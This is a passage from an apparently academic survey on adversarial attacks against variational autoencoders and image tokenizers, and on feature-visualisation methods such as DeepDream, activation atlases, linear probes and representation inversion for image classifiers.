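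Raising β changes both quantities. Camuto and colleagues show that the best encoder distribution for a given decoder is proportional to p(z)·p(x|z)^(1/β), so a higher β gives the image less weight and moves the distribution towards the prior. Suppose an image is a single pixel of brightness x, and the decoder outputs the latent's value with noise of variance 1/99. The best encoder has μ = 0.99x and σ = 0.1 at β = 1, and μ = 0.75x and σ = 0.5 at β = 33. Changing the pixel by 0.1 shifts the mean by about one standard deviation at β = 1 but only 0.15 standard deviations at β = 33. However, with the second encoder, a pixel of brightness 1 is reconstructed as 0.75 on average, and the encoder's noise alone puts the output more than 0.2 away from that average about 69% of the time.

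Kuzina and colleagues tested whether this protection extends to the reconstructions. They attacked VAEs with different values of β, aiming each of 50 pictures of clothes at 10 targets. Even at large β, the reconstructions of the attacked images still resembled the target's reconstruction more than the original's, and the attacked inputs were no more visibly distorted. This happened even though the divergence between the latent distributions of the original and attacked images shrank as β rose, which seemed to show that the encoder was becoming more robust.

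The one-pixel example suggests why the two measures can disagree. Raising β from 1 to 33 reduces the movement of the mean by only a quarter, but it reduces the KL divergence about 44-fold, because the divergence divides the squared movement by the variance. A decoder that receives the mean could therefore change its output nearly as much as before. To judge how far an attack has redirected a VAE, researchers need to compare the reconstructions as well as the latent distributions.

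Kuzina and colleagues also attacked NVAE, a VAE for photographs of faces with many levels of latents. The attack worked best when it tried to match the target's latents at only the two highest levels. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the attacked photographs scored 0.97 against the originals, but their reconstructions scored 0.25 against the originals' reconstructions and 0.65 against the targets'. The reconstructions took on general properties of the target, such as the orientation of the head, the hairstyle and the smile. When the attack tried to match eight levels, the reconstructions stayed slightly closer to the originals. The high levels seem to control the overall arrangement of the face, so matching lower levels too may use some of the limited change allowed to the photograph on details.

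### The directions in which an encoder stretches most

Camuto and colleagues' formula condenses the Jacobian into a single number, which cannot show which pixel changes are dangerous. Khan and Storkey (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, keep the whole matrix. They write the encoder as f(x) = μ(x) + ε⊙σ(x), where ε is random noise and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. For a small input change η, averaging over the noise gives the expected squared movement of the latent vector as ηᵀGη, with

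G = JμᵀJμ + JσᵀJσ

Jσ contains the rate at which each standard deviation changes with each pixel. Geometers call G a pullback metric because it uses distance in latent space to measure changes in pixel space. Two changes to an image can be equally long in pixel space but differ in length under G.

The eigenvectors of G are perpendicular directions in pixel space, and the eigenvalue of each is the factor by which the encoder stretches squared lengths along it. Suppose an encoder has two eigenvalues above zero, 9 and 0.25. A change of length 0.1 along the first eigenvector moves the latent vector by √9 × 0.1 = 0.3, and a change of the same length along the second moves it by √0.25 × 0.1 = 0.05. No change of that length can move it further than 0.3, so for small changes the first eigenvector is the strongest attack. If the image has 784 pixels and all other eigenvalues are zero, a change of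 that length in a random direction typically moves the latent vector by about 0.011. Such a gap would explain why random noise of the same size has so little effect.

If σ is constant, changing the image along the leading eigenvector u moves the latent vector along a direction v, and the pixel gradient for v also points along u. The attack therefore finds the latent direction most sensitive to small changes in the image, whereas a dream uses gradient ascent along a direction that the researcher chose.

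Khan and Storkey moved images of digits, clothes and faces one step along their leading eigenvectors. The images looked much the same, but their reconstructions changed considerably. They then trained 50 models on digits and another 50 on clothes, with values of β from 0.01 to 10, and found that the largest eigenvalue fell as β rose. Their second score, an entropy computed from the eigenvalues, is harder to interpret. They take a low value to mean that the encoder stretches all directions about equally, but for eigenvalues with a fixed sum, entropy is highest when they are equal. The matrix also describes only small changes to an image, so for larger ones an attacker has to recompute it along the way or return to an ordinary gradient search.

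### Empty regions between the prior and the encoder

Khan and Storkey trace the vulnerability to a mismatch they call the posterior–prior gap. The reconstruction term favours narrow distributions that keep different images apart, while the KL term pulls every distribution towards the same broad prior. Training balances the two, and the encoder's distributions together do not fill the prior evenly. Suppose a VAE with one latent places half the images near −1.5 and half near 1.5, with σ = 0.1. The prior is densest at 0, but the decoder almost never received a value near 0 during training, so training did not determine what it should output there. An attack that pushes the latent vector into such a gap can produce an image that belongs to neither group.

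This explains why a reconstruction looks strange once the latent vector is in an empty region. It explains less convincingly how a small input change moves the vector so far, which depends on how steeply the encoder's output changes with its input. It also doesn't explain a successful targeted attack, which moves the vector close to that of a real image, where the decoder works normally. Even then, the input is unusual in some way. Kuzina and colleagues found that an anomaly score based on the VAE objective was consistently higher for attacked faces than for real photographs.

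Raising β narrows the gap but blurs the reconstructions. Khan and Storkey propose mixup training instead. It blends two images pixel by pixel, x_m = αx_i + (1 − α)x_j, and their latent vectors in the same proportion, z_m = αz_i + (1 − α)z_j. An added penalty,

‖z_m − f(x_m)‖ + ‖g(z_m) − x_m‖

makes the encoder map the blended image to the blended vector and the decoder g map the vector back to the image. On digits and clothes, this reduced the largest eigenvalue. The remedy has limits, since it does not guarantee that every gap is filled. It also specifies what belongs in the gaps somewhat arbitrarily: halfway between a 3 and an 8, the decoder learns to output two faint digits on top of each other.

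### Latent traversals and what the encoder responds to

Researchers more often explore an autoencoder's latent space with a latent traversal. They encode an image, change one latent variable in small steps while holding the others fixed, and decode each result. If the face in the output gradually turns to the left, they conclude that the variable represents the angle of the head.

The same procedure works for any latent direction. The blog post *Decoding The Thought Vector* describes a "smile vector" made by averaging the latent vectors of several smiling faces. Adding it to the latent vector of another face makes the decoded face smile. Decoding the smile vector on its own gives a generic, vaguely feminine face with an exaggerated grin, so the average may also include traits that often accompany a smile in the collection.

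The post then searches for such directions automatically. It applies dictionary learning, an early relative of the sparse autoencoder, to a face VAE. This method rewrites each latent vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Adding a single entry to a face's latent vector changed the face's angle, lighting, facial hair or expression.

Because a traversal tests the decoder and a latent attack tests the encoder, the two can disagree about the same latent. In the three-pixel world in which natural images always have a dark third pixel, suppose that an autoencoder has two latents:

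z₁ = x₁ + 4x₃ and z₂ = x₂

and that its decoder outputs the image (z₁, z₂, 0). It reconstructs every natural image perfectly. A traversal of z₁ brightens the first pixel and nothing else, so z₁ appears to represent the first pixel. The strongest attack of length 0.1 on z₁ adds 0.024 to the first pixel and 0.097 to the third. It raises z₁ by 0.41, and the decoder responds by brightening the first pixel by 0.41, although that pixel has hardly changed in the input. To judge from the attack, z₁ is mostly about the third pixel.

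The traversal describes z₁ correctly for natural images, but it cannot show the third pixel, because the decoder never uses it. Only the attack exposes the encoder's sensitivity to that pixel. Dataset examples can show whether the encoder's response matches the decoder's output on natural images. *Decoding The Thought Vector* retrieved such examples for some of its dictionary entries and found strongly lit faces and people wearing sunglasses, so the two matched for those entries.

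A decoder's output also reflects what it learned in training. The post applied the same method to NeuralTalk2, a network that turns a photograph into a latent vector and then into a caption. Combining the entry for "statue" with one for snowboarding produced a caption about a statue of a man riding a horse rather than a snowboard, presumably because the decoder's training captions described such statues. The decoder in an image autoencoder could likewise turn an unusual latent vector into a familiar picture and hide what was unusual about it.

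A decoder can also have adversarial examples. Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, searched for small changes to the latent vector, rather than the input image, that altered the decoded image as much as possible. Reconstructions of digits, clothes and faces deteriorated as the allowed change grew. Versions without random latents held up better than VAEs, whereas Tabacof and colleagues had found a slight advantage for VAEs under changes to the input. Robustness can therefore differ between the encoder and decoder of one model. Khan and Storkey's matrix can account for both. If Jg is the decoder's Jacobian, JμᵀJgᵀJgJμ measures how an input change alters the reconstruction through the latent means, so a latent movement that doesn't affect the decoder's output no longer counts.

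### The autoencoders inside image generators

The early experiments used small models, but VAEs have since become a standard part of image generators. Stable Diffusion generates images in the latent space of a VAE and uses the VAE's decoder to turn the result into pixels. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, describe this VAE as trained primarily for high-fidelity reconstruction. By Camuto and colleagues' reasoning, a VAE trained this way should have precise latents and little protection against small input changes.

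Programs such as PhotoGuard and Glaze exploit this weakness on behalf of photographers and artists. They add faint changes to a picture so that a generator cannot edit it or imitate its style properly. *CAT* (2025) attributes their effect to distortion of the latent representation. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) supports this with an experiment that attacked the generator's latents directly, bypassing the VAE's encoder. Without the encoder's gradients to exploit, the attack became much weaker, so the encoder appears to be the more fragile component. The attack without a target has found another use in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026), which turns it against programs that identify generated images by how well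 an autoencoder reconstructs them. (The decoder can serve an attacker as well: *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches Stable Diffusion's latent space for images that fool a separate classifier.)

Lee and colleagues repaired the encoder by training it to handle attacked images while keeping the decoder fixed. On pictures altered by PhotoGuard, the average squared error of the reconstructions fell to less than a fifth of its former value. Reconstructions of unaltered photographs improved on three of four quality measures and worsened slightly on the fourth, so here robustness did not require the heavy blurring that a high β causes. An extra penalty kept the new latent vectors close to the original encoder's. Without it, reconstructions of unaltered photographs had a smaller pixel error but looked less realistic.

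Many recent systems use discrete image tokenizers, autoencoders that replace each part of the latent representation with the nearest entry in a fixed list of codes. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) altered a photograph of a train so that its latent vectors, just before this step, moved towards those of another image. They changed each pixel by at most 4/255 of the brightness range, about 1.6%. A language model that received the resulting tokens described a panda at a zoo. Tabacof and colleagues' observation that small distortions barely affect autoencoders therefore does not extend to these larger models. They had half expected this, because large and complex models generally seemed easier to attack.

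Counting how many of a tokenizer's latent codes change can also be misleading. In attacks that failed to change a classifier's answer, about 125 of an image's 128 codes changed on average. A tiny movement can make a different code the nearest one, and the new code may have almost the same effect on the classifier. Attacks that were about equally harmful to classification also differed in how much they damaged reconstructions. They left the subjects clearly recognisable in images from one tokenizer, FlexTok, but badly distorted those from another, TiTok.

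The effect also depends on the attack's target. For a third tokenizer, UniTok, Bhagwatkar and colleagues compared attacks that targeted another image's latent vectors with attacks that targeted a wrong label. Both fooled the classifier. Decoding the latent vectors from the image-targeted attacks gave images that had moved towards the target, and the classifier mislabelled these too. Decoding those from the label-targeted attacks gave images close to the originals, which the classifier labelled correctly. The label-targeted attacks had therefore changed the latent vectors in ways that affected the classifier but barely affected the decoder.

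## Dreaming the units of an image classifier

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is a convolutional network that won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet challenge, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its layers run from mixed3a, near the input, to mixed5b, just before the output. Gradient ascent on the pixels returns mostly noise for images the size of photographs, which are far larger than the 12-pixel patches that Erhan and colleagues used. Researchers developed several of the techniques that produce recognisable dreams while working on this network.

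### DeepDream

*Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a post on Google's research blog, described a way to exaggerate whatever a network detects in a photograph. The researchers let an arbitrary picture determine which features the search amplified, rather than picking a feature in advance. Google released the program a few weeks later as DeepDream, and its psychedelic images made "dreaming" a popular name for this kind of optimisation.

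DeepDream maximises ‖f(x)‖², the sum of the squared activations in one layer. The gradient of half this quantity is Jᵀf(x), which is the gradient of an ordinary dream with the direction v replaced by the photograph's own latent vector. Suppose a patch of cloud activates a bird unit at 3 and a fish unit at 1. The bird unit then has three times as much weight in the gradient, so, other things being equal, the first step does more to make the cloud look like a bird than like a fish. The program recomputes the latent vector after each step, so the features it has just strengthened get more weight in the next one.

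The direction stays fixed in a dream grown from noise, whereas DeepDream's direction depends on the photograph and keeps changing. If animal faces appear in a picture of clouds, the layer must contain units that respond to animal faces, and something in the clouds must have activated them a little. The picture does not show which units these are, or whether their weak response to the original clouds affected the network's answer. *Feature Visualization* recommends DeepDream's objective for getting an impression of a whole layer, and other objectives for studying individual features.

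### Scores and probabilities

In hidden layers, Olah and colleagues usually dreamed whole channels. For an output class they had to choose between two objectives, because the network first computes a score for each class, the logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

A search that maximises a class's probability can succeed by lowering the other classes' logits. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the first class has a probability of 88%. Lowering the second logit to −2 raises this to 98%, although the image contains no more evidence for the first class. This may be why Olah and colleagues got better pictures by maximising logits, but they mention that the softmax may also make the search harder. The gradient of pᵢ includes pᵢ as a factor, so if all 1,000 classes start out about equally likely, this factor shrinks the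 gradient a thousandfold.

Maximising the logarithm of the probability removes the factor. Nguyen and colleagues prefer the logarithm in their survey, because an image that maximises one logit may raise another even more. For example, an image that maximises the logit for the hartebeest, an antelope, is likely to activate the unit for the similar-looking impala too, and may not show what distinguishes the two. Olah and colleagues had tried the logarithm and found it no better than the plain probability.

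### Where the noise comes from

Part of the noise in unconstrained dreams arises because convolutional networks shrink an image as they process it. Olah and colleagues point to strided convolutions, in which a filter skips positions as it moves, and to pooling, which merges neighbouring responses. Both leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

A row of pixels shows how this happens. Suppose a filter adds up three pixels and moves along by two, so it covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Apart from the first, every odd pixel falls under the filter twice and every even pixel once. If the search maximises the total response, the gradient along the row is 2, 1, 2, 1 and so on. Each step therefore brightens the odd pixels twice as much as the even ones, and stripes one pixel wide build up even though the filter weights its three pixels equally.

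Olah and colleagues do not claim that this explains all of the noise, which they think is closely related to adversarial examples. If the search runs long enough, the picture also shows some of what the unit detects in ordinary photographs, but the noise dominates.

### Penalties, random shifts and Fourier space

Frequency penalties reduce the noise directly. One such penalty, total variation, adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. It is 5 for the striped row (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) and 1 for the row (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), which has one sharp edge. The penalty therefore discourages the stripes more than the edge, but it still discourages the edge, and a unit may well respond to edges. Blurring the image at every step has the same drawback. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its edges, reduces this problem somewhat.

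Random transformations instead cancel the stripes by averaging. Shifting the row by one pixel before a step swaps the odd and even positions, so over many random shifts the gradient averages 1.5 at every pixel. Broader patterns remain because a shift of a few pixels hardly affects how well they match the filter.

The third technique uses a Fourier transform to rewrite the image as a sum of waves, from broad swells of brightness to fine stripes, and the search adjusts the strengths of these waves instead of the pixels. Olah and colleagues rescale the waves so that all frequencies have equal energy. Suppose that fine waves are typically a tenth as strong as broad ones in natural images. The search then controls each fine wave through a number that is multiplied by 0.1. This scaling reduces the gradient for that number to a tenth, and the effect of each change to a tenth again, so in plain gradient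 ascent the fine wave grows at a hundredth of its former speed. Olah and colleagues treat colour similarly, using the correlations between colours in the training images.

Rescaling does not change which images score highest, but it can change which of many local peaks the search reaches. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or also acts as an image prior. Activations kept rising as they ran the search for longer, so it had not converged, which suggests that rescaling affects speed. But rescaling also reduced noise when they switched off every other constraint.

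Their usual recipe combined it with random transformations. They ran 2,560 steps, and before each step they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. None of these rules contains information about what a dog or a building looks like. If a dog's face appears in such a dream, it must have come from the network, though the rules may have removed fine texture that the unit also responds to.

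### Units that respond to several things

A clear dream can mislead because it shows only one of the inputs that activate a unit. In InceptionV1, the dream of unit 143 in layer mixed4a looks like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and downward curves. To find out whether the eyes matter, Olah and colleagues optimised several images at once and added a diversity term, which favours differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mainly to the texture of fur. The dataset examples, which included a spoon with a similar colour and texture, supported this.

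The diversity term compares images by their Gram matrices. For two channels i and j, the matrix entry is

Gᵢⱼ = Σ (activation of channel i × activation of channel j)

with the sum running over all positions in the image. It records which channels are active together and ignores where, so it describes style and texture more than layout. The term is the negative of the cosine similarity between the matrices, added up over all pairs of images. Moving a dog's face from left to right hardly changes its matrix and gains almost nothing. Replacing fur with metal changes it a great deal.

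For unit 9 in mixed5a, the method produced several kinds of ball, but for unit 55 in mixed4e it produced cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues took units like unit 55 as a sign that single neurons may be the wrong thing to study. However, the pressure to make the images differ can add unrelated details, such as eyes. A new element in a diverse dream is therefore a hypothesis to check against dataset examples, as Olah and colleagues did with the fur.

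The survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes another approach, activating a second unit along with the first. Dreams for "candle" plus "castle" show something like a castle on fire, while those for "candle" plus "piano" show a candle on a piano. Both kinds of dream activate the candle unit strongly.

### Dreams of directions and sums

Dreaming a sum of units means maximising (v₁ + v₂)·f(x). When Olah and colleagues added a unit for black-and-white images to a unit for mosaics, they got a black-and-white mosaic. The result could have activated only one of the units, since an image scores 10 on the sum whether it activates each unit at 5 or one at 10 and the other not at all. The combined picture is therefore some evidence that a single pattern can activate both units, but it doesn't show that later layers treat the sum as a feature.

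They also dreamed random directions in the latent space. Many looked meaningful, though less often than single units did, which fits both Szegedy and colleagues' original observation and Bau and colleagues' later count. They chose the published examples of random directions for being interpretable. In 2017, they wrote that they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions, or whether particularly meaningful ones existed.

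### Learned priors

Hand-made rules keep an image smooth but do little to arrange its parts. A dream of "bell pepper" may contain pieces of pepper scattered across the picture, so it doesn't show whether the classifier learned the shape of a whole pepper or only its shiny green skin. To find out, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a learned prior in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016). Most of their experiments were on CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet.

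Their prior is a generator network G that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image. The code has the format of the activations in fc6, one of CaffeNet's last layers. In training, G received the fc6 activations of real photographs and learned to rebuild the photographs. It had to produce an image close to the original in its pixels and in its CaffeNet features, while a further network tried to tell its output from real photographs. To dream a unit h, the search then solves

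max over y of [ h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖ ]

with both networks fixed. It changes only the code y, 4,096 numbers in place of the 154,587 colour values in a 227 × 227 image. After clipping each number to the range that real photographs typically produce, Nguyen and colleagues obtained much better images.

The dreams looked almost like photographs, with a single table lamp in the middle of the frame or a lawn mower on grass, though the faces of people and animals came out badly. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that even the output layer captures the global structure of objects, contrary to an earlier suggestion that classifiers learn only distinctive colours and textures. In a network for recognising scenes, they also found a hidden unit that responded to television screens and to people on television.

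Two of their choices limit these conclusions. First, they tried many random settings and kept those that gave the best-looking images, and they found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable it was. The realism therefore came partly from selection by eye. Second, the images depended on which layer of CaffeNet supplied the generator's code. For the same unit, codes from the earlier, convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, and only codes from the later layers gave coherent objects. A fragmented dream is therefore weak evidence that a classifier does not represent whole objects.

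The method also worked less well on InceptionV1, and worse still on ResNet, a deeper network whose design differs more from CaffeNet's. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that either the generator is mismatched to the network or the gradient weakens as it passes through more layers. Under either explanation, a blurrier dream from one network does not mean its units represent objects less clearly.

### Separating the prior from the network

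Olah and colleagues questioned whether details in images made with a strong prior come from the prior or from the network, and the same question applies to this generator. Nguyen and colleagues had already addressed this with an experiment. They trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered ones. For one network, the altered photographs were cut into quarters and reassembled in random order; for another, their colour channels were swapped; for the third, they were blurred. They then dreamed the output units with the same generator as before, which had never learned to produce altered images.

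Dreams of the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out detail, while dreams of the ordinary classes usually looked normal. The generator can therefore produce unnatural properties when a unit responds to them.

The reply is less convincing for details that are natural and common in the generator's training data. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if a dream of "lawn mower" contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit responds to grass. But the generator was also trained on ImageNet, where mowers often stand on grass, so it may add grass to any picture of a mower. The experiment with altered classes doesn't rule this out, because it tested what the generator can produce, not what it adds by default.

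In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues write the search in a form that keeps the two influences apart. Each step changes the image by

ε₁ × gradient of log p(y|x) + ε₂ × gradient of log p(x) + random noise

where p(y|x) is the classifier's probability for the chosen unit and p(x) is the probability of the image under the prior. Setting ε₂ to zero gives a search without a prior. The formula shows how heavily a given dream relies on the prior, but not which details it contributed, and the survey still lists rigorous evaluation as an open problem.

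Testing the hypothesis on real photographs is more reliable. The survey gives an example in which Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would make a captioning network produce "A bird is sitting on a branch" and got branches without birds. They suspected that the network relied on the branch, so they took a real photograph of a bird on a branch and erased the bird. The caption still mentioned a bird. The edited photograph did not come from the generator, so any tendency of the generator to add branches could not explain this result.

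### Later constraints and vision transformers

A newer method, MACO (2023), returns to Fourier space and does not use a generator. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes how it splits each wave into its magnitude (its strength) and its phase (where its crests fall). MACO fixes the magnitudes at those of natural images and optimises only the phases. Erhan and colleagues had fixed the total length of the image. MACO in effect fixes the length separately for each frequency, so fine noise cannot be stronger than fine detail is in natural images. Magnitudes alone reveal little about which objects an image contains, so the constraint is unlikely to be the source of a recognisable object in a dream. However, it forces every dream to contain a natural amount of fine detail, even for a unit that responds only to smooth areas.

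VITAL (2025) steers the search towards images whose activations inside the network have statistics similar to those of real images. This makes it closer to a learned prior than MACO is, so there is more doubt about where a detail in its images came from.

Zhu and Cangelosi extended dreams to the intermediate layers of a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and represents each patch by a vector. Its attention mechanism lets every patch influence every other from the first layer on. Because the network has no convolutional channels, they treated each entry of the vector as a channel and combined its activations over all patches. They then optimized each image in Fourier space for 1,000 steps with random transformations. The dreams showed fine dots, lines and stripes in the first two layers, larger groupings in layers 3 and 4, and patterns spanning the whole image in layer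 5.

Zhu and Cangelosi compared this transformer with three convolutional networks. All four produced red and black spots for "ladybug", but the transformer's dreams were more diffuse, which they attribute to its reliance on attention. They judged the images by eye and report no quality score. The transformer also had 86 million weights, compared with 4 to 26 million in the other networks, and they found the search harder in large models. The comparison therefore does not show whether the diffuse images come from attention, model size or an incomplete search.

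Zhu and Cangelosi used almost the same objective to make adversarial examples. They started from a photograph, raised the logit of a wrong class for 30 steps and penalised roughness in the change. They had to allow changes of up to 0.05 per pixel for the transformer, compared with 0.01 for a ResNet. The changes to the transformer's inputs formed a grid, perhaps because it cuts images into square patches, while the ResNet's grid was faint or absent. As with the stripes in the three-pixel-wide filter, the network's architecture produced a pattern in the optimised image that is unrelated to the class.

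### Activation atlases

Dreaming one unit at a time gives little idea of how a whole layer is organised, because natural images activate many units together. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) instead dreamed combinations of activations taken from real photographs. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded the latent vector at one random position in each. They used a program called UMAP to arrange the vectors on a plane so that similar ones lay close together. They then drew a grid over the plane, averaged the vectors in each cell and dreamed each average.

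Their search for an image whose latent vector h matches the average v maximised

(h·v) × cosⁿ(angle between h and v)

and not the dot product alone. Suppose v has length 1. An image with a latent vector of length 10 at 60° to v has a dot product of 5, and so beats an image with a latent vector of length 4 that points exactly along v. With n = 1, the scores become 2.5 and 4, and the image that matches the combination better wins.

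They labelled each cell with the class it most supports. To estimate this support, they multiplied each activation by the rate at which it raises the class's logit and summed the results. At layer mixed4c, one corner of the atlas shows animal heads, followed by fur, legs and feet, then bare ground, beaches and water. Another region shows people, although few ImageNet classes are about people, and its cells support classes such as "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie". In mixed4c, sand and water occupy separate cells that both support "sandbar", but in mixed5b they have merged into one.

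An atlas draws only on combinations that occur in the sampled photographs, so it avoids some of the oddities of a dream pushed to an extreme. It still depends on choices unrelated to the network, such as the layout program and grid size. Vectors in the same grid cell may also be far apart in the original space, and their average may then not resemble anything the network produces for a real image.

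### A baseball and a grey whale

Carter and colleagues also made atlases for pairs of classes, placing each dream according to how much more it supports one class than the other. In the atlas for "grey whale" and "great white shark", one dream on the shark's side looked partly like a baseball and supported the class "baseball" most strongly. They inferred that the network was using one detector for both the red stitching on a white ball and a shark's pink mouth and white teeth.

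Carter and colleagues used this to predict how the network would respond to edited photographs. When they pasted a small picture of a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball". Similarly, the atlas for "snorkel" and "scuba diver" contained a round, shiny metal object that supported "steam locomotive", apparently because the network used the same detector for locomotives and air tanks. Adding noodles to a photograph of a frying pan to change the answer to "wok" worked less well, which they expected because the noodles were nearer the middle of the atlas for those two classes.

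They then tried ten patches for each pair of classes on 1,000 training photographs. The classifier's answer changed to the intended class about 40% of the time, and about half the time when they chose the best corner and size for the patch. Since a patch also covers part of the original object, they compared each one with a patch of random noise.

These images are adversarial in a looser sense than Szegedy and colleagues' examples, since anyone can see the baseball and no algorithm designed the change. Patches made by optimisation are far more reliable, but the hand-made ones test what a person understood from the atlas, using a real object that no search had adjusted to exploit the network. The test confirms that baseballs push the answer towards sharks, but it is weaker evidence that the shared detector is the reason, because the baseball may also act through other units. Carter and colleagues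 add that many comparisons reveal no such patch and that they tested only one network.

### Class dreams and atlases in pathology

Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, applied both methods to microscope images of human tissue. Their network was UNI, a large vision transformer for pathology, and they trained a layer on top of it to identify the tissue or cancer type. They dreamed each class by maximising its logit for 8,192 steps in Fourier space. For the atlases they used layer 14 of 24, because earlier layers showed only simple structures and later ones broke up into specialised fragments.

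Four pathologists independently labelled real and generated images. Gustav and colleagues measured the pathologists' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Images | Labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Real tissue | nine tissues | 0.75 |
| Class dreams | nine tissues | 0.31 |
| Atlas | nine tissues | 0.58 |
| Atlas | small set of cancers, adenocarcinomas grouped | 0.82 |
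| Atlas | eleven cancers, adenocarcinomas grouped | 0.37 |
| Atlas | eleven cancers, all separate | 0.11 |

Some dreams showed what a pathologist would look for, such as the large empty vacuoles of fat tissue or densely packed lymphocytes. Others were ambiguous, especially those of smooth muscle and of the connective tissue around tumours, which also look alike under a microscope. Gustav and colleagues found that the atlases were hardest to read where the experts also disagreed about real images, and concluded that the ambiguity comes from the tissue rather than the method.

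That explanation cannot account for the class dreams. Agreement fell from 0.75 on real images to 0.31 on dreams of the same nine tissues, so much of the ambiguity arose in making the dreams. The atlas did better on these tissues, perhaps because its images are optimised towards latent vectors averaged from real images, while a class dream maximises a logit. The two also probe different layers, which could explain part of the gap. Gustav and colleagues stress that agreement measures whether experts recognise the same thing in an image, and does not validate the model's reasoning.

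### Directions found by linear probes

To find a direction for a particular concept, researchers often train a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates the latent vectors of images with the concept from those of images without it. The probe's weights give this direction, called a concept activation vector. Many studies take high probe accuracy as evidence that the direction represents the concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested this assumption on 148 concepts in a ResNet-50, using 50 training images with each concept and 50 without it.

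For each concept, they first trained an ordinary probe, ran it on images without the concept, and collected 50 that it wrongly accepted. They then trained a second probe to separate these false positives from other images without the concept, so the training images for the second "car" probe included none labelled as containing a car. On new images, the second kind of probe detected the concepts with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary kind and 50% for guessing. The directions of the two probes for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet".

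Dreams showed what the two had in common. For "car", the ordinary direction produced stretches of road and vegetation, and so did the direction learned from false positives. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues then removed the shared part,

v − (v·w)w

where v is the ordinary direction and w the one from false positives, both of length 1. Road and vegetation became much less prominent in the dream. They also trained probes to match the outline of the object in each image, and the resulting dreams had less background, with fewer roads around the cars and less water around the boats.

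Some of the overlap may be legitimate, since a van mistaken for a car also has wheels and shiny metal, and a direction for cars should respond to these. Moving a latent vector along the ordinary probes' "dog" direction raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most unrelated classes, so these probes had captured something the network uses. The problem lies more with the probes than with the network. They were trained on a hundred images, far fewer than the dimensions of the latent space, and could separate all of them perfectly, which leaves many directions that fit equally well.

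The researchers expected the dream to show a car, but it showed a road, which disproved their assumption. Another error was hard to detect in the dreams. Many probes for "building" relied on the upper corners of the image, possibly to detect sky. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found this by mapping which parts of real photographs contributed to the probes' output.

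## Dreams and inversions of robustly trained classifiers

An activation atlas dreams images that match the average latent vector of many photographs. Representation inversion does the same for a single photograph x. The search starts from an unrelated image or from noise and solves

min over x′ of ‖R(x′) − R(x)‖

where R(x) is the latent vector at the penultimate layer. A classifier computes its class scores from this vector alone, so two images with the same R get the same answer. In a ResNet-50, R turns about 150,000 colour values into 2,048 numbers, so a great many images must share almost the same vector. If the search returns one that looks nothing like x, then the network does not need what people see in x to produce R(x).

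Early inversions used an image prior. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) describes the early layers of convolutional networks as largely invertible, which seems to conflict with the existence of adversarial examples. To explain this, the paper suggests that adversarial noise is very unlikely to occur in natural images, so a search restricted to natural images would not encounter it.

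### One photograph with another's latent vector

Without such a restriction, an inversion may reveal almost nothing about the target. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, altered a photograph to match the latent vector of an unrelated one, changing each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. They tested 100 random pairs on layer fc7 of CaffeNet. The altered photographs still looked like the originals, but the network never gave them their original class and gave them the target's class in 95% of cases, although the search used no labels.

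On average, the distance between the altered photograph's latent vector and the target's shrank to 12% of its original size. In 71% of pairs, the altered photograph and the target had the same three nearest neighbours among the training images. By two other measures, the altered photographs' vectors looked typical of natural images near the target, whereas vectors from label attacks did not.

Sabour and colleagues then repeated the attack on a CaffeNet with random weights. With orthonormal weights, a common type of random weights, the gap again shrank to 12%. An untrained network has learned nothing about photographs, so a successful match alone is not evidence that a network has learned strange features. They also computed changes from a linear approximation of the trained network around the starting photograph. These changes left at least 80% of the gap, which counts against the theory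 that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear.

### Robust training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average classification error L(x, y) over images x with labels y. Robust training minimises the error on the worst image near each x:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of L(x + d, y) ]

For each training image, an inner search finds the small change d that raises the error most. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the changed image its original label.

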